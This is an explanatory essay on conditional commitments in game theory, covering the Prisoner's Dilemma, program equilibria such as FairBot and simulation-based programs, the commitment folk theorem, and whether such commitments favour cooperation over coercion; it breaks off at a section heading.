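# Conditional commitments and whether they separate cooperation from coercion

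## What are conditional commitments, and what is proposed?

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that sets what an agent will do for each thing another agent might do or commit to. The standard example is "I will cooperate if you do." Game theorists study these rules because people, firms and states often end up worse off than they need to be because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, and a binding rule removes much of the need for trust. Researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems also study them, since one program can in principle read and check another's instructions, which people can't do with each other's intentions.

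The threat "I will punish you unless you pay" is also a conditional commitment, because it fixes a response to each thing the other party might do. A blackmailer and a trading partner may therefore both want the ability to make such commitments, and anyone who builds it for the trading partner has to consider how much the blackmailer gains.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is by that player's own lights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players, here Row and Column, each choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D) without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff stands first in each cell:

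| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

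Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates two pressures that can lead players to defect. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2), and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting on a defector (1 − 0 = 1). Arms races are the usual example, since both countries would be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm alone. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

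The default outcome is what the players would get if nobody made a commitment. In this game it is the Nash equilibrium, where each player gets 1. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Row's best reply yields 5 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, so Column hurts Row most by defecting, and Row's minmax payoff is 1. Column can't lower this by randomizing, because if Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row can defect and expect 1 + 4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0.

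In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's default payoff equals its minmax payoff, but this is a peculiarity of the game. Suppose Column could also destroy Row's property at some cost to itself. Column would have no reason to do so by default, so the default outcome would stay the same, but Row's minmax payoff would fall. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such action, which makes it an easy test for commitments.

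### What a commitment can depend on, and who has to agree to it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others believe that the actor will follow through. A commitment device is whatever binds the actor. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options altogether. An invading army that burns its boats is using a hard device, because it can no longer retreat. In the game above, a fine of more than 2 on Row's defection would be a soft device, since Row would then do better by cooperating whatever Column did. Reputations, contracts, trusted third parties and tamper-resistant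 hardware can all be commitment devices, and an AI agent with fixed instructions might itself be one.

Dafoe and colleagues then distinguish commitments by their content and by whose consent they need. An unconditional commitment binds an agent to an action whatever happens, while a conditional one depends on what others do or on other events. A single agent can put a unilateral commitment into effect, while a multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, takes effect only once several parties have agreed to it.

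The fine on Row's defection is unilateral and unconditional, and it doesn't help Row. Column knows that Row will cooperate, so Column defects and gets 5, leaving Row with 0. If Row commits to defecting instead, Column still defects and both get 1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point, building on a 2009 model by Renou in which an agent commits by ruling out some of its own actions. Such commitments can improve outcomes in games where giving up a threat encourages others to cooperate, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma no unilateral commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation.

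Suppose Row commits to play C if and only if Column plays C. Column now gets 3 by cooperating and 1, rather than 5, by defecting, so Column cooperates, and so does Row. A single conditional commitment by one side therefore solves the problem, as long as Row's device can learn what Column is doing, or is bound to do, before it acts. One way to provide this knowledge is a program equilibrium, in which the players submit programs that can read each other.

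Dafoe and colleagues describe conditional commitments as "much more powerful" than unconditional ones because they can support "the precise promises (or threats)" that a cooperative venture may need. But a unilateral conditional commitment is typically harder to construct, which they think is probably because the agent must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Players may also have to reveal their commitment strategies or the source code of their models, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes as a practical obstacle.

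The distinctions between unilateral and multilateral commitments, and between conditional and unconditional ones, can blur in practice. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state unilaterally commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states commit to the same. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a set of unilateral conditional commitments like this can be equivalent to one multilateral unconditional commitment. They also suspect that most conditional commitment devices in society are already multilateral. If so, everyday experience of conditional commitments is mostly experience of contracts, and it may be a poor guide to what happens when one party can make them without anyone else's agreement.

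### The worry about coercion

"More powerful" refers to the range of things conditional commitments can do, and the parenthesis "(or threats)" shows that this range includes threats. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this among the possible downsides of their own programme. They define coercion as an actor's efforts "to get something from another through threats or the use of force". They argue that cooperation at least leaves the cooperators better off, while coercion carries no such guarantee and may just move value to whoever is better at coercing and expose everyone else to harm. They list commitment among the abilities that serve both cooperation and coercion, since it makes promises and threats more credible.

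Their definition relies on the word "threat" without explaining it, and that omission causes most of the problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses a looser notion of coercion. In its example, one user, Rita, commits herself through an AI assistant, and another, Robert, may experience coercion in the sense that his options have shrunk. On that notion, many ordinary commitments coerce somebody. It also counts verifiable commitments among the opportunities that assistants offer, because they might let people, firms or states explore far more binding agreements than they could face to face.

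Ransomware shows how a conditional commitment can be both a promise and a tool of coercion. A victim who expects to lose the files anyway has no reason to pay, so, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes, the attack works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data upon payment. Taken by itself, that commitment is a promise: "I will give your files back if you pay." The hacker keeps it, and it makes extortion profitable. The report also warns that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if actors could make credible threats conditional on complicated demands. The precision that would make conditional commitments useful for such threats also makes them useful in negotiation.

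Dafoe and colleagues say that coercive ability is sometimes worth having. A contract, for example, helps two strangers trade because each submits to punishment for breach, so contracts would not work if nobody could punish. They also hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. When both sides get better at coercion, the gains should largely cancel, as they do when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up.

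Commitment is an awkward case for that argument. Clifton illustrates "commitment races" with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Each driver wants to throw out the steering wheel first, so that the other has to swerve. If both do it, they crash, so their equal powers of commitment do not cancel out. Mutual transparency might let one driver notice in time that the other is about to do this, but it also gives each driver a reason to do it, because there is little point in throwing out a steering wheel if nobody sees.

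### Differential progress

Developing an ability faster is not obviously an improvement if it serves both cooperation and coercion. The usual response is differential progress, which means advancing the abilities that favour cooperation ahead of those that favour coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, aims for significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on capabilities that are equally useful for deceiving or disempowering others. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin presented an early version of the idea in a seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series. Commitment was one of their two examples, and they warned that the ability to commit to a peaceful agreement can also facilitate coercive commitments.

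The Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum illustrates differential development with cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on whether fast cars or seat belts arrive first. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the curriculum, says that certain commitments could help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that commitments can also serve threats and extortion. It does not identify what would play the role of seat belts for commitments. According to the curriculum, the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer", and in practice researchers weigh the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish. A call for grant proposals from the Foundation invites work on the extent to which differential development of beneficial capabilities is possible.

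In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, Clifton writes that better ways of making credible commitments, especially contracts that courts enforce, seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. Clifton asks which features of increased credibility produced these gains, and notes that the law has never enforced every kind of commitment. A person can sign an enforceable contract to deliver grain, but typically cannot ask the state to lock them up if they fail to carry out a threat. Clifton also acknowledges that research on credible commitment might make threats more effective and more likely.

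These sources agree, but they are not independent, because Allan Dafoe and Jesse Clifton are both listed as trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The sources share a diagnosis and leave open which kinds of commitment ability, if any, could serve as the seat belt.

### Two versions of the proposal

Conditional commitments are an obvious kind to promote, since they produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma where unconditional ones fail. The weak version of the proposal is that conditional commitments favour cooperation. The strong version is that the conditional form excludes threats, so an agent able to make only conditional commitments could cooperate but not coerce.

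The claim that conditional commitments "favour" cooperation may mean only that they make cooperation attainable where simpler commitments do not. The payoffs above prove this for one game, and both Dafoe and colleagues and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* support it. Differential progress requires the stronger claim that spreading the ability to make such commitments would help cooperators more than it helps extortionists. Neither work argues for this stronger claim. When Dafoe and colleagues ask which kind of commitment might be biased towards cooperation, they suggest multilateral mechanisms rather than conditional ones, and only as a question.

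None of these authors defends the strong version, and several have written things that contradict it. One example is the phrase "promises (or threats)". Another is Clifton's example of two agents in dispute over a prize. Each may commit to carry out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, or unless the other accepts a particular split. Clifton labels the second option "cooperating", but both options are conditional and they differ in the size of the demand. The illustrative program in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* is also a conditional commitment by any definition, and it is more aggressive. Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

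The strong version is better understood as an interpretation suggested by the standard examples. The textbook conditional commitment is "I cooperate if you do", and the textbook aggressive one is the unconditional commitment of a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Someone who knows only these two examples could easily conclude that the condition makes the difference. But a large firm can help everyone coordinate by committing unconditionally to a technical standard that others can build around, and a blackmailer's commitment is conditional, since he threatens to act only if the victim refuses his demand.

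One clear case of a conditional threat would refute the strong version. The weak version, in the sense that matters for deciding what to build, is a claim about proportions, so judging it requires knowing what conditional commitments can enforce besides mutual cooperation, and how much of that the other party would have had reason to refuse.

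## How does "I cooperate if you do" make cooperation stable?

Row's commitment to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates works easily as long as Column makes no commitment. But if Column has the same kind of commitment device, neither device can produce an action until the other has.

### Two conditions that depend on each other

Suppose both players commit to matching the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these commitments, so the commitments don't determine which one happens. Now suppose Row commits to matching Column's action, while Column commits to doing the opposite of Row's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both break Column's commitment, and the two remaining outcomes break Row's, so no outcome satisfies both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives both cases and adds a commercial one. Two shops each advertise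 a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would then have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible.

One response is to keep the conditions on actions and add a rule for cases where they fit several outcomes or none. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, do this with sentences like "I go on vacation if you go." If several outcomes fit and one of them is at least as good for everybody as the others, the players get that one. If nothing fits, or if the players would disagree about which outcome is best, they all get the worst payoff in the game. Two matchers in the Prisoner's Dilemma then cooperate and get 3 each, and a player who switches to mismatching gets 0. But somebody has to impose the worst payoff, or the players need a shared understanding of what follows a disagreement. The assumption is also so strong that, as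 Bastianello and Ismail note, it can make any outcome stable when there are four or more players. This suggests that much of the stability comes from the penalty for disagreement.

Kalai and colleagues change the condition so that a device responds to the device the other player has chosen, rather than to the action that device produces. Each of Row's devices has a list that assigns one action to every device Column might choose, and Column's devices have similar lists. Once both players have chosen their devices, two look-ups give the two actions, and neither look-up depends on the result of the other.

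The same change solves the shops' problem. Each advertisement now contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's *posted* price. If both shops post $500 and undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. Advertisements that promise to match a competitor's price already work roughly like this, but they can help sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on markets with few sellers in which such promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

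### A program that looks for its own copy

A computer program is a natural device of this kind because it is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs C or D, and the players get the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to a 1988 article by Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz in 2004.

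Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma says, in effect, "if your program equals mine, cooperate, otherwise defect." Suppose Row submits it. Column's options, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, look like this:

| Column submits | Row's program plays | Column's program plays | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of Row's program | C | C | 3 |
| "Always defect" | D | D | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | D | C | 0 |
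| "Toss a fair coin" | D | C or D | 0.5 on average |
| The same rule in different words | D | D | 1 |

Column can get 5 only by defecting while Row's program cooperates. This can't happen, because Row's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy cooperates back. If Column uses any other program, the most it can get is 1. The same holds for Row, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium. A player who abandoned mutual cooperation in the original game gained 2, but here that player loses 2. The difference comes from the rule's "otherwise" clause, which fixes what happens if the other side doesn't comply. The rule also removes the circularity, because comparing two texts takes a finite number of steps and doesn't require either program to predict the other.

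Conditional programs make mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable too. If Row submits "always defect", Column can't get more than 1 and may as well submit the same program. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium in the program game, as long as players may submit programs that ignore their input.

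### Flexible and tough lawyers

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their model with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive in the settlement, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate when they face another flexible lawyer and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. A spouse may also turn up without a lawyer and simply act, and in that case the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance which action it will be. With the usual payoffs, the wife gets:

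| Her choice | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates, no lawyer | He is aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Be aggressive, no lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is at least as good as every alternative in each column and strictly better in the first. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The wife doesn't have to trust her husband or guess what he will do, because no other choice would leave her better off whatever he does. If he reasons the same way, they both get 3.

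The divorcing couple are in a better position than players choosing among programs. If Column submits a differently worded copy-checker, Row would have done better to submit that version, so no single copy-checker is the best choice against every program. The couple avoid this problem because there is only one kind of flexible lawyer and everyone recognises it.

In the table, a husband who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0 against a flexible lawyer, just as he would against a tough lawyer or an aggressive wife. He can always secure 1, his default payoff, by being aggressive. So if he refuses to make a commitment, he loses only the gain from cooperation.

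Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. Unlike real lawyers, the lawyers in the example come in two types that are visible to others. The example shows what such devices would achieve if they existed, and later research on programs is largely an attempt to build them without assuming that recognition is easy.

### Cooperation by proof

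Exact matching makes it very hard for programs to recognize others that follow the same rule. If Column renames a variable or adds a comment, the programs no longer match and both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a list of approved partners, but somebody would have to compile the list in advance and check that each partner cooperates back. In practice, the players would have to agree on a text before they play.

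A player cares about what the other program does rather than how it is written, so Row's program could instead run Column's program to see what it does. But if Column's program works the same way, each run of one program starts a run of the other, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of running the opponent's program. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode programs and statements about them. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. Column can't get 5 against an unexploitable program, so none of Column's programs earns more than 3 against it.

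FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual defection at first seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which outcome occurs. It says that if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the premise sounds like a truism, but formal systems of this kind can prove the premise only for statements that they can prove anyway.

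*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* is one of several works that apply the theorem to FairBot, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. Suppose P has a proof. FairBot's condition then holds, so FairBot cooperates and P is true.
3. Step 2 only requires reading FairBot's code, so the formal system can itself prove "if P has a proof, then P."
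4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both programs therefore have the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues show that the argument also works when the two FairBots are written separately rather than copied. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The two programs can be in different programming languages and even rely on somewhat different axioms.

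The argument favours cooperation because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a version of FairBot, called "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Two copies of the second program defect against each other, even though it cooperates by default, because the same reasoning produces a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues have verified this with Lean, a proof-checking system.

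Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when the cautious program meets the lenient one, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the labels C and D throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the lenient program cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the lenient program's owner gets 0. A generous otherwise clause fails to secure cooperation in both matches.

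FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. Being able to verify the other side's rule thus protects cooperators from exploitation, but it also lets a program find cooperators it can safely exploit.

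Finding proofs takes computation, so Critch and colleagues limit the length of proof each program will consider. Ten characters is too few for a proof that "always defect" defects, so with that limit the lenient program cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof. Given a large enough limit, the cautious program still cooperates with its own copies, but it may fail to recognize a cooperator if the proof that it cooperates is too long. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that cooperates with everything except one named program. Whether the cautious program can find a proof of this opponent's cooperation within its limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

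The prospects are worse for most real software, since nobody knows how to prove much about the output of a large neural network. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows how a program can simulate its opponent without an endless regress. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program plays against it and copies that move.

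When two such programs meet, Row's program simulates Column's, which may simulate Row's, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates unconditionally, and each program above it copies the one below, so every program in the chain cooperates. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the players meet only once, and the earlier rounds are simulated.

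Column can try to exploit the chance of unconditional cooperation. If ε is 0.05 and Column always defects, Row's program cooperates one time in twenty and Column expects 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Column's program can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game, because it receives the same input in both. It can only defect with some fixed probability, and defecting one time in ten yields about 2.91. With these payoffs, no program of Column's gets more than 3 as long as ε is at most one third. Against an unconditional defector, Row expects 0.95, slightly less than the 1 it would get with FairBot, which would always defect.

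Simulation treats programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs, and it works on programs that nobody can interpret. Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's view that it also takes less computation than proof, but they reply that a well-organised search for proofs can bypass loops that a simulation would have to run.

Simulating the other player's program once isn't always enough to make cooperation stable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which the first player has $3 and may keep it or send it to the second. Money sent doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the second player's program keeps everything with probability *q*. If the first player simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulated program returns $4, the second player's expected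 payoff in dollars is (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). When *q* is small, this is more than the $2 earned by always returning $4, so the second player gains by cheating occasionally. If the first player simulates the program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times, the expected payoff is (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than $2. In the equilibrium the paper proposes, the second player's program simply returns the $4, so only the first player's commitment has to be conditional.

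With three players, the regress returns, because a program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For small ε that is more than one, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number that limits how deep its simulations may go, then give the programs it simulates random numbers that place them at shallower levels. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, this construction supports essentially the same wide range of outcomes as exact matching.

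Without a shared source of random numbers, programs that simulate each other can fail to make cooperation stable. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. Any two pirates can each hire a lawyer, and the lawyers enforce a split of 9 apiece whatever the third pirate does. The first pirate always reaches the gold first, so the other two can't hurt him by defecting and can deter him only by hiring lawyers at the same moment. If their programs draw random numbers independently, one may detect his planned defection when the other doesn't. Against the programs that Cooper and colleagues propose, a first pirate who defects three quarters of the time expects more than 10.6 pieces, compared with 10 from cooperating. They also prove that no programs relying on simulation alone can make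 full cooperation stable in this game, given a mild condition that prevents programs from running forever as a punishment.

That limit applies to punishments that several parties must coordinate. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can punish alone, and Oesterheld's original program is enough.

### When the code is only partly visible

All of these constructions assume that each program sees all of the other's code, which the owner of a valuable model may not want to allow. Duclaux and colleagues weaken this assumption with a model in which each program receives a belief about its opponent, meaning a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. The belief can range from identifying the program exactly to containing no information.

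Their main theorem is that partial visibility doesn't help if each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. In that case, leaving aside players who randomize over programs, the only stable outcomes are those that were stable in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Row's program can reward or punish only what it observes, so if Column can switch to defection without changing what Row observes, Column will. For example, if Row knows only how Column's program behaved on a set of trial inputs, Column can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on others. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the trial from the real encounter.

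Duclaux and colleagues use computation to study visibility levels between the extremes. The visibility level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They have eight programs, including the cautious and the lenient one, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each program cooperates if it sees at least a certain probability, called its caution level, that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full visibility.

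Cooperation appears abruptly as visibility rises. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection when visibility is 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.48. At a caution level of 0.5, the visibility threshold is 0.14, while programs that require certainty need full visibility. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common, and every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. This partly answers the worry that mutual defection also remains stable, since it was still an equilibrium in these games and the populations moved away from it.

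The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from eight hand-picked programs, and a few of the match results depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues resolve those matches the other way, high visibility still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The theorem about undetectable changes is more robust, and it shows what the players must be able to verify. Column must be unable to defect without Row's program detecting it, but Row doesn't need to know everything about Column's program.

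If two agents can verify each other's rules to that standard, they can secure mutual cooperation in a single encounter. They don't need to meet again, as players who rely on tit for tat do, or have a court inspect the outcome and punish whoever defected, because each agent's rule already specifies how it will respond to defection. Each agent still needs some assurance that the program it was shown is the one that will act. The response in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also mild, because an agent that refuses to cooperate meets defection, as it would have if nobody had made a commitment.

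## Which other bargains can the same commitments enforce?

The commitment "I cooperate if you do" offers an even exchange, but the same kind of device can bind Row to an uneven one. Suppose Row commits to cooperating with probability 0.4 if Column cooperates, and to defecting if Column defects.

With the payoffs used so far, Column expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2 from cooperating and gets 1 from defecting. Column therefore cooperates, and Row expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Both do better than the default outcome of 1 each, but Row gains 3.2 and Column gains only 0.2. This is a lopsided bargain, an agreement that leaves both parties better off than the default outcome but gives one of them nearly all the gain.

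Row can get a slightly better bargain. If Row cooperates with probability *p*, Column expects 3*p* from cooperating, so cooperation is worthwhile for Column when *p* is above one third. Just above that point, Row's expected payoff is almost 4.33 and Column's is barely more than 1.

The uneven rule has the same otherwise clause as "I cooperate if you do", so Column can still refuse the bargain and be no worse off than by default. Row gets almost the whole gain without threatening Column with anything worse than the default outcome.

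### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that for every two-person game with finitely many actions, there is a single collection of voluntary commitment devices with which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs can be reached in a Nash equilibrium. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players could get it, on average, by choosing at random among combinations of actions with agreed probabilities. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax payoff.

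In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minmax payoff is 1, so the theorem covers every feasible pair in which both get at least 1. Here are some of them:

| Agreement | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Column cooperates, Row cooperates with probability 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| A coin toss decides whether both cooperate or both defect | 2 | 2 |
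| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

All five are equilibria, because a player who departs from any of them gets at most 1. Two are lopsided, and the last two are wasteful because both players would prefer 3 each.

The name "folk theorem" comes from the study of repeated games. Patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs, because each can punish the other in later rounds. Commitment devices support the same set of payoffs in a single meeting, a parallel that Kalai, Kalai and colleagues set out in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same work.

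The result doesn't depend on Kalai and colleagues' particular devices. Bastianello and Ismail prove a similar theorem for two players who condition on each other's actions and get the worst payoff in the game if their conditions clash. Any combination of actions is stable in their version as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action.

### What "voluntary" means

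Kalai and colleagues call a collection of devices voluntary if each player can still play the original game without committing. Each player must be able to simply take any action, whatever device the other player has chosen. The other player's device can detect that the player hasn't committed, but it must respond in the same way whichever action the player has picked.

A game in the same paper between a Trend Setter and a Copier shows why the second requirement matters. Each can fight in style A or style B, or give up. If both fight in the same style, the Copier gets 3 and the Trend Setter gets 1. If their styles differ, the payoffs are reversed. A Trend Setter who picks a style by tossing a coin therefore gets 2 on average against a Copier who fights. If the Copier's device had access to the result of the toss, it could match the style every time and hold the Trend Setter to 1. Keeping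 the choice private protects the Trend Setter's minmax payoff of 2.

"Voluntary" means no more than that. The other player's device may treat a failure to commit as a refusal and respond as harshly as the game allows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest response is defection. If Column could also destroy Row's property, Column's device could do so whenever Row failed to commit. Row would then be worse off than in the default outcome, yet the theorem would still count Row's commitment as voluntary.

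### How the proof works

A second game from the paper, called fight-or-relinquish, is harder to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so by default both fight and get 2, which is also each player's minmax payoff. No single cell gives both players more than 2. To share the prize of 10, the players have to randomize between the two cells in which one of them fights alone.

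They can't do this well by randomizing separately, because they would sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with the same probability, the best probability is 5/8, which yields only 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues report that, in the game with fighting styles, Tennenholtz's programs also give each player at most 3.125 when payoffs are equal. The players need a shared lottery that doesn't require either to trust the other to run it.

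The proof gives each device three parts:

1. An agreement, which assigns a probability to every combination of actions. An even agreement in fight-or-relinquish gives probability one half to "player 1 fights alone" and one half to "player 2 fights alone".
2. A number between 0 and 1, which the player picks at random.
3. A fallback action, which the player draws from the strategy that holds the other player to their minmax payoff. In this game the fallback is to fight.

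If the two devices contain the same agreement, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines which combination of actions the players take. For example, if player 1 picks 0.7 and player 2 picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3. Because 0.3 is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If the devices contain different agreements, or if either player hasn't committed, both players take their fallback actions.

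Neither player can gain by departing from an agreement that gives them at least their minmax payoff. Choosing a different number doesn't change the odds, because as long as the other player's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the fractional part of the sum. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, because either player can keep it fair alone. If a player switches to a different agreement, the devices fail to match, the other player's fallback takes over, and the player who switched gets at most their minmax payoff.

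The even agreement gives the players 5 each. The same argument works if player 1 fights alone with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.2, which gives them 8 and 2. Player 2 then gains nothing over the default outcome but can't do better by leaving. Reversing the probabilities gives 2 and 8. All three agreements, and every agreement between them, are equilibria of the same game of devices.

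Kalai and colleagues also describe a contract that runs this kind of lottery with two envelopes. Two people want something that can't be divided, such as custody of a child. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, the first person gets custody, and if they differ, the second does. Anyone who picks their number by a fair coin toss has an even chance of getting custody, whatever the other person writes.

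More transparency can weaken a punishment. In the game with fighting styles, a player punishes by choosing a style at random. If the other player's device could read which style was coming, it could pick the better reply and escape part of the punishment. The proof therefore uses devices that can't react to each other's fallback actions. Each player must be able to see what the other has agreed to without seeing exactly how the other would punish.

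The full theorem needs infinitely many devices for most games, because probabilities can take infinitely many values. This is little practical obstacle, since Kalai and colleagues prove a finite version in which all probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*, and tenths are enough for the players to reach the bargain of 4.2 and 1.2. They also say that the technique extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their actions.

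### When the players have private information

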